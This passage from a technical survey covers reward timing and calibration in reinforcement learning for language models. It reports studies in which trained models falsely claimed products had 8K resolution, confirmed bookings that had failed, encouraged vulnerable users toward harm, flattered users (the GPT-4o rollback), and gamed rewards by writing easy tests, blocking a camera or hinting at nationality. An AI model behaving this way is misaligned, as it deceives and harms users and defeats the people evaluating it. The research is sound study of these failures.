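At 100 steps, the policy therefore learns nothing from about 95% of the groups. For a similar simplified model, *h1* (2025) proves that training on the final reward alone requires batch sizes that grow exponentially with task length. The problem also occurs in practice. *InT* reports that more than 80% of groups had no successful rollout at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

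*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) attributes further noise to changes in an agent's chance of success during a task. Suppose half of an agent's searches find the right document, and the agent completes the task 80% of the time after a successful search but 20% of the time after a failed one. GRPO compares every rollout with the overall average of 50%. Even the best step available after a failed search will therefore usually get a negative advantage.

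Several methods try to divide the credit more finely. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the policy summarises its own work and cites certain turns as critical. The method compares the cited actions across successful and failed rollouts and uses the comparison to strengthen the updates to the cited turns. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead re-estimates the value of each step after the task ends.

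A developer could also train a model to score each step as it happens, but *My FAULT* (2026) warns that learned step rewards invite reward hacking. If the model scores a step before its consequences appear, the reward is premature instead of late, so the developer needs to check the scores against outcomes. Zhang recommends doing this by restoring the environment to its exact state before the step, then running both the original action and an alternative to the end under the same conditions. The average difference in final reward measures how much the step contributed relative to that alternative. Logs alone may not be enough, because they can look the same whether the action helped or did harm.

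### How people handle delayed consequences

People can make large, systematic mistakes when feedback arrives late. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, asked 49 people, including MIT students, economists and company presidents, to manage the industry that makes capital equipment in a simulated economy. In each period they decided how much new equipment to order, trying to match production capacity to demand. The screen showed every variable, and there was no time limit.

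Orders from other industries rose once, from 450 to 500 units, and stayed there. With the best response, capacity would have differed from demand by an average of 19 units and settled five periods after the increase. The participants' average difference was 591 units, 31 times as large, and only four people regained balance within the 36 periods. A typical participant kept ordering while earlier orders were still on their way, and had far too much capacity when everything arrived. In 27 of the 49 trials, Sterman found no significant evidence that participants allowed for equipment already on order.

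The same mistake appeared in the Beer Distribution Game, which Sterman analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each ordering beer from the next. Customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stays there. In the 11 games with reliable records, teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. On average, players took account of only 34% of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a restaurant customer who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come yet.

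Most players also blamed the customers for swings that the players' own orders had caused. When asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew it rising and then falling sharply.

The investment experiment had another difficulty besides delay, because ordering equipment also raised the demand for equipment. When Sterman simulated the average participant's ordering rule with a constant delivery delay but without that effect, capacity settled quickly without oscillating. Fu and Gonzalez found that people's performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated play.

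Training a policy on the total cost of a whole beer game would penalize it for ordering too much. If scoring stopped in week 20, however, the score would include the early shortages but miss most of the surplus, because stocks in Sterman's games usually peaked between weeks 25 and 30. Training would then reward the over-ordering that made the players' costs so high.

### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

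In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied premature rewards in chatbots that give consumer advice. In their main setting, a user wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, but the user has to ask about them. The user then buys one or leaves.

True utility is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the required feature. If they buy a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and the user pays $1,000 for another suitable one, the utility is 0.8.

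The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. A language model played the user and gave the ratings. Satisfaction rose during training, but true utility fell below zero, so users would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Another version used reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the simulated user found out whether the purchase met the requirement before giving a rating. An exaggerated claim could still win a sale, but it could not change whether the television met the requirement. Liang and colleagues argue that rating after the outcome gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, provided its claims cannot influence the simulated outcome. The outcomes came from a model of the world, which might be wrong.

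Researchers then tested both kinds of training on 200 people, with half using each chatbot. Everyone gave one rating after the conversation and another after buyers had learned whether their product was suitable.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
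| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who compared only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. The later ratings were 1.09 points lower than the immediate ones for the first chatbot and about the same for the second. A builder can look for such a gap by scoring a sample of rollouts again once the outcome is known, without holding up training. If both sets of scores rank the rollouts in much the same order, early scoring is probably good enough for that task.

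The human study was narrow, with ten shopping scenarios and pre-written chatbot replies. It also tested the effect of better information more than the effect of delay. A television already had or lacked 8K resolution when the user gave the first rating, so an independent product sheet would have helped as much as waiting.

### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train a model directly on users' reactions, which cost almost nothing to collect but usually come before the user has seen how the advice turns out. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and gave a good rating, but a real customer would find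 out later, at the airport.

Another of their settings depends more directly on timing. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

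Such habits can develop even when few users are vulnerable. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

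A milder problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement from OpenAI's news page, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

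Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but most of OpenAI's evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had reacted positively, then began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. The trial relied on the same kind of early approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to showing that this approval was a flawed measure.

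OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. The case is therefore consistent with the theory of premature rewards but does not show how much they contributed. *Position* (2026), an essay on AI and well-being, argues more generally that preference labels from single sessions favour immediate satisfaction over longer-term outcomes, but it does not test this experimentally.

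### Whether any study varies delay alone

There is less evidence on delayed feedback than on wrong or missing feedback. Egashira and colleagues planted one fault at a time in a grader and observed what a language model learned from it. No comparable study appears to have changed only how long the reward takes to arrive while keeping a language model's tasks, grader and outcomes the same.

Researchers have tested delayed rewards in simpler settings. *Disentangling Dynamics and Returns* (2019) delayed each reward by a set number of steps in simulated movement tasks and gave any outstanding rewards at the end of the episode. Every algorithm tested did worse as the delay grew. *MDP Playground* (2019), a collection of toy environments, also lets researchers vary the delay on its own. These experiments measured how well the agents learned, not whether they became overconfident or hacked their rewards.

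Studies of language model agents usually vary the length of the task, which changes more than the delay:

- *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 interactions. With a limit of 5, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too early in tests. With a limit of 20, it learned more slowly and credit assignment was noisier.
- *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that a fixed limit of 50 interactions helped on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across several apps, but made training unstable on another agent benchmark, BFCL.
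- *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking by coding agents. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with over 25,000. The paper mainly attributes this to the growing number of parts that have to work together.

The work on premature rewards has a similar limitation. Liang and colleagues changed what the judge knew, and the simulated users in the study by Williams and colleagues were short-sighted but had other weaknesses too. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon made manipulation worse. Neither study tested whether premature rewards make a model overconfident in its own answers. For now, it is reasonable to expect late rewards to slow learning and premature ones to favour behaviour that looks good, but we have no good basis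 for predicting how strong either effect will be.

### Rewarding a plan before seeing its results

Waiting for the outcome can also backfire, because an agent with many steps may use the early ones to make its final score easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore propose relying on an early judgement. Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

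immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The optimization is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn to plan ahead as far as the overseer can.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code that was scored on those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 on the first step, and the code then earns 1 on the easy tests but only 0.5 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 2 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits the step with 1 in both cases, so it gives easy tests no advantage.

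Across ten random seeds, the model given ordinary training learned to write overly simple tests and earned a high training reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but wrote better code.

In a grid game, an agent had to push a block into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected the block going in. The agent had two blocks and could score twice by using one to obstruct the camera's view. It learned to do this when later rewards counted over a longer horizon, but with MONA it pushed in a single block, as intended. But a short horizon worked well only if the approval was accurate enough. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably.

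An agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that simply returns the expected test results. The researchers don't recommend it for most current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

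MONA and RLHS take opposite approaches to outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues showed how using outcomes can bring reward hacking back. In their task, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, so ordinary training taught the model to hint at it through the summary's tone. MONA prevented this when approval was based on a judgement of the summary itself. When approval was based on the decisions a separate, frozen model made after reading the summary, the hints returned because they led to better decisions.

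Which of the two methods is safer depends on whether the policy can more easily influence the prediction or the measured outcome. The shopping chatbot could change what a buyer expected but not what the television could do, so waiting for the outcome was safer. The test-writing model could make its own final score easier to earn, so it was safer to judge the tests before seeing how well the code did on them.

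## Measuring what training does to a model's confidence

A rising training reward may not show how confident the model has become in its answers, so a builder has to measure its confidence before and after training. Several ordinary choices in this comparison can make a model look better calibrated when it is just as overconfident as before, or worse calibrated when its confidence has not changed.

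### Setting up a before-and-after test

The builder needs a saved copy of the model from before training and a set of questions that training will not use. The test then has five parts:

1. Ask both versions the same questions, with the same prompt and sampling settings.
2. Measure confidence the same way both times, at the same point in the output.
3. Take the right-or-wrong labels from a more reliable source than the training grader.
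4. Report accuracy, average confidence and the number of questions the model answered, alongside the expected calibration error (ECE).
5. Repeat the test on a type of task that training did not include, and on questions that have no answer.

A small question set gives noisy results. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, by chance. With groups of that size, a fall in ECE from 0.15 to 0.12 is weak evidence of better calibration. With 1,000 answers in the group, the average gap is about one point.

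The number of questions answered matters because training can change which questions a model attempts. Suppose a model declines the 30 hardest of 100 questions. It answers the other 70 at 80% confidence and gets 56 right, so its ECE is zero. After training, it answers all 100 at 80% confidence and gets 59 right, which gives an ECE of 0.21. Its confidence and accuracy on the original 70 are the same as before, and the ECE rose because the model now guesses at the other 30 and gets only 3 right. A builder who looked only at ECE would think the model had become more confident on every question.

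Unanswerable questions test whether a model declines when it should, but a model that declines everything would get a perfect score on them. The set therefore also needs answerable questions of the same type, so that the builder can count unnecessary refusals.

Good calibration on familiar tasks may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Ma and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities change smoothly as a question changes, whereas the right answer can change abruptly. If training has made a model almost certain of its answer to one question, the model will probably stay almost certain of that answer on a similar question where it is wrong.

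### When ECE falls but confidence does not

Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in every answer, and training raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.35 to 0.15. Users will see fewer overconfident mistakes, but the model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it is still 95% for both.

Average confidence shows this. If a paper doesn't report it, a reader can often estimate it by adding the model's ECE to its accuracy. This sum equals the average confidence when the model is overconfident in every group.

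*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct answers. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA in one experiment and on 500 content moderation decisions in the other. In each experiment, they also tested the models on a related dataset that was not used in training. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its final answer, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The table shows the smallest model's results in per cent. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE.

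| Test set | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (familiar) | Before training | 67.5 | 29.9 | 97.4 |
| | Supervised | 68.6 | 7.4 | 75.9 |
| | GRPO | 73.7 | 24.4 | 98.1 |
| XSTest (unfamiliar) | Before training | 74.9 | 23.0 | 97.9 |
| | Supervised | 76.0 | 11.9 | 87.9 |
| | GRPO | 79.8 | 20.2 | 100.0 |

GRPO reduced ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test set, but the implied average confidence after GRPO was between 97.7% and 100% every time. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the fall in ECE to higher accuracy, and their plots show almost the same distribution of confidence before and after GRPO. The models were extremely overconfident before training and remained so, which a builder who looked at ECE alone could miss. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that GRPO causes overconfidence.

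The advantage of supervised training is also hard to interpret because the supervised models learned to answer immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Some of the difference in confidence may come from the reasoning rather than the training method.

### Where to read confidence when a model reasons first

Yaldiz and colleagues found a problem with using the probability of the final answer as a measure of confidence. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models, which reasoned before answering. In 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave its final answer a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was correct.

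To find out why, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near certainty. Once the reasoning is written, the answer's probability mostly measures how clearly the preceding text points to that answer. If the reasoning goes back and forth between B and C but ends with "so the answer is B", the model will still give "B" a probability close to 1.

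Comparing the probability of a model's final answer before and after training can be misleading if the original model answers at once and the trained model reasons first. In that case, the probability is likely to jump even if the model is no more confident overall. Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem, because an unsure model will give different answers in different samples.

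*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of six models that reason at length with that of ordinary versions built on the same underlying models. Each model worked through a question, assessed its confidence in the answer and chose one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

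Higher accuracy does not explain all of this. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042 against 0.129 for the ordinary version, though their accuracies were similar, at 72.7% and 71.8%. On a harder factual set, the reasoning version of another model, GLM-4, was 7 points less accurate than the ordinary version but still had a lower ECE, 0.209 against 0.246. Calibration improved gradually as the reasoning models worked through a question, and it got much worse when the researchers removed steps such as backtracking and considering alternatives. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning.

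These results count against any general claim that reasoning models are more overconfident, but they do not show the effect of reinforcement learning. The study compared finished models, which differed in much more than one training run, and at least one of the reasoning models was trained to imitate another model's output. The count of 33 is also somewhat uncertain because two of the six reasoning models have identical figures in the main results, which suggests a copying error.

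Long reasoning may therefore make a model's stated confidence more useful and the probability of its final answer less useful. A model that writes "Pericles came later, so probably not" has expressed some of its doubt and can use that text when it states a number. The probability of the final answer does not reflect most of that doubt. A builder should measure the kind of confidence that users or other software will rely on, and treat results for any other kind as weak evidence.

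### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Researchers noticed overconfidence in models trained with RLHF before RLVR became common. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as part of the evidence that RLHF tends to make models overconfident, possibly by concentrating probability on fewer outputs. They also looked for a cause in the reward model.

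Researchers took pairs of answers from the RewardBench dataset, each with a better and a worse answer, and attached a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score. This was true even of the worse answers, where low confidence would have been more appropriate. When the worse answer in a pair had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models gave the worse answer the higher reward much more often than before.

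Human preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so a reward model has little chance to learn what they should mean. It may treat a high confidence score as another sign of a good answer. A builder can run the same check on any reward model before using it in training, since the check requires no new human labels.

ECE shows the effect on trained models less clearly. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, and tested its stated confidence on six datasets with two styles of prompt. They describe ordinary PPO as harming calibration, yet ECE fell in 9 of these 12 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 when the model reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and the average confidence implied by these figures rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. Implied confidence rose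 in all 12 comparisons, mostly by one or two points. Ordinary RLHF therefore raised this model's confidence slightly, but gains in accuracy obscured the increase in the ECE scores.

A stronger effect appeared when the training prompts themselves asked for confidence scores. Leng and colleagues added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. These are the results with step-by-step reasoning:

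| Version of Llama3-8B | Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | CommonsenseQA | 0.710 | 0.193 | 0.903 |
| Ordinary PPO | CommonsenseQA | 0.736 | 0.177 | 0.913 |
| PPO with confidence requests | CommonsenseQA | 0.719 | 0.265 | 0.985 |
| Before PPO | TruthfulQA | 0.417 | 0.444 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary PPO | TruthfulQA | 0.411 | 0.473 | 0.884 |
| PPO with confidence requests | TruthfulQA | 0.408 | 0.554 | 0.961 |

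The reward model could now score the confidence statements directly, and confidence rose much more. The reward model's preference for high numbers is a systematic grading error, and a model can easily exploit it because writing a higher number takes no skill. Asking a model to report its confidence during training can therefore worsen its calibration unless the grader also checks whether the confidence was justified.

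### How right-or-wrong rewards concentrate probability

A right-or-wrong reward can make a policy more extreme, even though a program that checks answers doesn't give higher scores for confident wording. When nothing in a question reveals which answer is right, a policy gets the most reward by always giving the most likely one. For the yes-or-no questions where yes was right 60% of the time, that means always answering yes. Repeated samples will then all agree, even though the answer is wrong 40% of the time.

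Ma and colleagues describe this concentration as a structural consequence of rewarding whole rollouts for correctness. They show that a policy can earn the highest possible expected reward by putting all its probability on a single correct rollout. Any mixture of correct rollouts earns the same reward, so they go too far when they formally state that every best policy must concentrate on one. In practice, though, a solution that becomes more common by chance is also reinforced more often, and a right-or-wrong reward does nothing to bring the others back.

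Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on the 30 problems from a 2024 competition, sampling eight answers to each. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence also varied less between answers, with the variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

They measured overconfidence separately, counting only the groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, so that higher accuracy would not hide the change. This overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though the model had become more accurate. That is better evidence of harm than a change in ECE, but it comes from one model and a small test set. Together with the results of Yaldiz and colleagues, this increase suggests that the effect depends partly on how much room a model has to become more confident, since a model that starts at 98% confidence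 can hardly go higher.

Training can also make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* using the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer to the same question. A perfect score is 1, and random confidence scores 0.5. During GRPO training, accuracy kept rising while the AUC kept falling.

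They explain this by rewriting GRPO as a comparison of every right answer with every wrong answer in a group. Training pushes the right answer up and the wrong one down equally hard in every pair, including pairs where the right answer was already more probable. They report that in practice GRPO tends to overfit easy cases, which makes both right and wrong answers more probable. The mathematics shows only that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking, but the ranking did get worse in the models they trained.

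### Why training discourages "I don't know"

A right-or-wrong reward also affects whether a model answers at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a student who wants the best score should guess even when p is 1%.

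When the reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, GRPO can penalize a model for being honest. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Six give different wrong answers, one is a lucky guess, and one says "I don't know". The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65. The honest reply gets −0.38, the same as each wrong answer, so training makes it less likely. Training never makes the honest reply more likely, because its advantage is negative when another attempt succeeds and zero when none do.

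Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and methods. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Guessing also favours false precision, such as "September 30" when the model could justify only "sometime in autumn". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked certain, and only the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

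They trace only some of these errors to this incentive. Others occur because some facts appear so rarely in the text a model learns from that it cannot distinguish them from plausible alternatives. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any reinforcement learning. The incentive to guess helps explain why later training doesn't teach the model to decline those questions.

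In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how reinforcement finetuning affects refusals. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using a right-or-wrong reward. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then gave the models questions with missing or contradictory information. In one problem, the model had to find which number somebody erased from a list of consecutive integers, without being given the start of the list. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

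Refusals became rarer for every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on one set of unanswerable arithmetic word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The flaw was in the choice of training problems, which all had answers, so refusing was never right. The rewards were accurate, because refusing a problem that has an answer is a failure.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusal on those:

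| Test | 7B-Instruct, standard | 7B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | 1.5B-Math, standard | 1.5B-Math, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, arithmetic word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 4% |
| Refusals, factual questions | 9% | 99% | 16% | 35% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% | 70% | 70% |

The change worked well for the larger model but slightly reduced its accuracy on some tests. The smaller model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. o3-mini, the model that rewrote the problems, sometimes left them answerable. In a manual check of 300 rewritten problems, about 13% were unsuitable.

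The high refusal rate on factual questions is hard to interpret because none of those questions had answers, and the answerable tests all covered mathematics or closely related problems. Shi and colleagues infer that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but a model that had learned to decline anything other than mathematics would have produced the same result.

How often a model refuses to answer is also separate from how much confidence it states. A model could answer every question and still report 10% confidence in its guesses. The incentive to guess is a direct reason to expect fewer refusals, but it is a reason to expect overconfident statements only if the model's wording changes along with its willingness to answer. Scoring the stated confidence too would change the incentive, though this can conflict with training for accuracy.

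Current models still guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers and lets models abstain. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those where it abstains. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, and was slightly more accurate.

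These figures show that a developer can greatly reduce guessing from one model to the next without losing accuracy. They do not isolate the effect of training, because the models also differ in size, data, reasoning effort and many other respects.

A model can have a lower rate than another and still give more false answers. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to 10 of the remaining 20 has a rate of 50%. A model that answers 40 correctly and gives false answers to 12 of the remaining 60 has a rate of 20%, but it gives two more false answers.

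### How GRPO's normalisation adds overconfidence

Overconfidence can arise even when the reward is designed to prevent it. Bereket and Leskovec studied models whose only task was to state a probability, such as the chance that an experiment would succeed. A model that predicted q received a reward of log q if the event happened and log(1 − q) if it didn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model maximizes its expected reward by predicting the event's true probability, p.

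Write r(q, 1) and r(q, 0) for the two rewards, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the policy's average reward in each case. The true advantage of predicting q is

A(q) = p × (r(q, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − p) × (r(q, 0) − μ₀)

which is highest when q equals p. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation estimates this correctly apart from a constant factor, (G − 1)/G for a group of G rollouts. That factor makes the updates slightly smaller but doesn't change their direction.

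Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All the rollouts in a group face the same outcome, so the divisor depends on whether the event happened. Call it σ₁ if it did and σ₀ if it didn't. For large groups, the expected advantage becomes approximately

A_GRPO(q) = (p/σ₁) × (r(q, 1) − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀) × (r(q, 0) − μ₀)

If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, this would favour the same prediction as before. But when most predictions are above one half, log(1 − q) varies more across them than log q, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁. Dividing by σ₀ therefore shrinks the penalty for predicting too high more than dividing by σ₁ shrinks the reward. The policy then predicts higher probabilities, which widens the gap between σ₀ and σ₁ and increases the bias.

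A group of two makes the effect easy to see. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the two rollouts predict 70% and 80%. These are the advantages of the prediction of 80%:

| Outcome | Chance | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | +0.067 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −0.203 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.014 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training favours the correct prediction of 70%, because the rare loss from predicting 80% is three times as large as the usual gain. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, so only their frequency matters and training favours 80%. When 80% is compared with 90%, the higher prediction again gets +0.40, so training keeps raising the prediction until it reaches the highest number available. In a group this small, the division makes the reward depend only on which prediction was closer, and not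 on how much closer it was.

To test this, Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model was a simple table that chose one of 99 predictions, from 1% to 99%, for each category. With standard GRPO, it learned to predict 99% for every category whose true probability was above one half and 1% for every category below it, which resulted in an ECE of 0.239. GRPO without the division and PPO recovered the true probabilities almost exactly, with ECEs of 0.002 and 0.005. Limiting the size of each update, as many training algorithms do, made almost no difference.

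They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real gene experiments. The model read a description of a pattern of gene activity in a cell and predicted the chance that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect that pattern. The researchers tested it on genes whose suppression it had not seen in training.

| Method | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
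| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all three methods, so a builder who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The reward on held-out data was more informative, because it began to fall early in the standard GRPO run. Bereket and Leskovec still evaluated that run at the same late stage as the others to see where it would end up, so stopping when the reward began to fall might have given a smaller error.

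Their remedy applies to models that earn rewards for stating probabilities, but it does not remove the other pressures towards overconfidence. Wang and colleagues had already left out the division in their GRPO runs, and confidence still became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because their reward measured only correctness.

### Finding the cause of overconfidence

In Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment, every reward was based directly on the actual outcome, with no delay or grading errors. The model still became about as overconfident as its 99 possible predictions allowed. Shi and colleagues' models also learned to guess from mathematics problems that came with correct answers. Misleading feedback is therefore only one possible source of overconfidence in a trained model. The same is true of people, some of whom stayed overconfident after accurate feedback.

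A builder can check whether grading errors caused a rise in confidence by training two copies of the same model with the same algorithm and tasks, one with the usual grader and one with a much more accurate grader. The builder then tests both copies against the more accurate labels. If average confidence rises from 80% to 95% in both, grading errors did not cause the rise, and the form of the reward or the update rule is a likelier explanation. If it rises to 95% with the usual grader but only to 85% with the better one, grading errors probably account for about 10 of the 15 points. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because two single runs could differ that much by chance.

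## Rewarding a model for knowing how sure to be

When a better grader doesn't stop a model from becoming overconfident, the builder can change what the reward measures. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so researchers have tried penalizing wrong answers, scoring stated probabilities and changing the update rule. These methods often improve calibration a lot on familiar tasks and less on new ones. They can also backfire, because a policy can learn to game a confidence reward like any other.

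### Penalising wrong answers

The simplest change makes a wrong answer worse than no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3 and a threshold of 90% needs 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

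Suppose a group of eight attempts in GRPO contains six wrong answers, one lucky guess and one honest "I don't know". A penalty of 1 for wrong answers raises the honest reply's advantage from −0.38 to +0.90, although the lucky guess still gets +2.33. If the other seven attempts are all wrong, training with the penalty makes only the honest reply more likely.

Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for benchmarks and want the threshold written into each prompt. If the penalty for a wrong answer is unstated, a model that answers more often does better when the penalty is small, and one that declines more often does better when the penalty is large, so no single model is best. With a stated threshold, one model can be best at every setting by adjusting when it declines. They call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.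 A builder could use the same rule in training and vary the threshold from prompt to prompt.

A large penalty can also stop a weak model from learning. A model that gets 20% of its attempts right loses 7 points per answer on average at the 90% threshold, so declining is its best choice. Once it declines on every attempt in a group, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing more about the task. An abstention also shows only that the model's confidence was below the threshold, not how far below.

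### Scoring a stated probability

A builder can get more information by asking for a number. Suppose a model reports confidence q and is right with probability p. Its average Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the score is best when q equals p. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the scores are:

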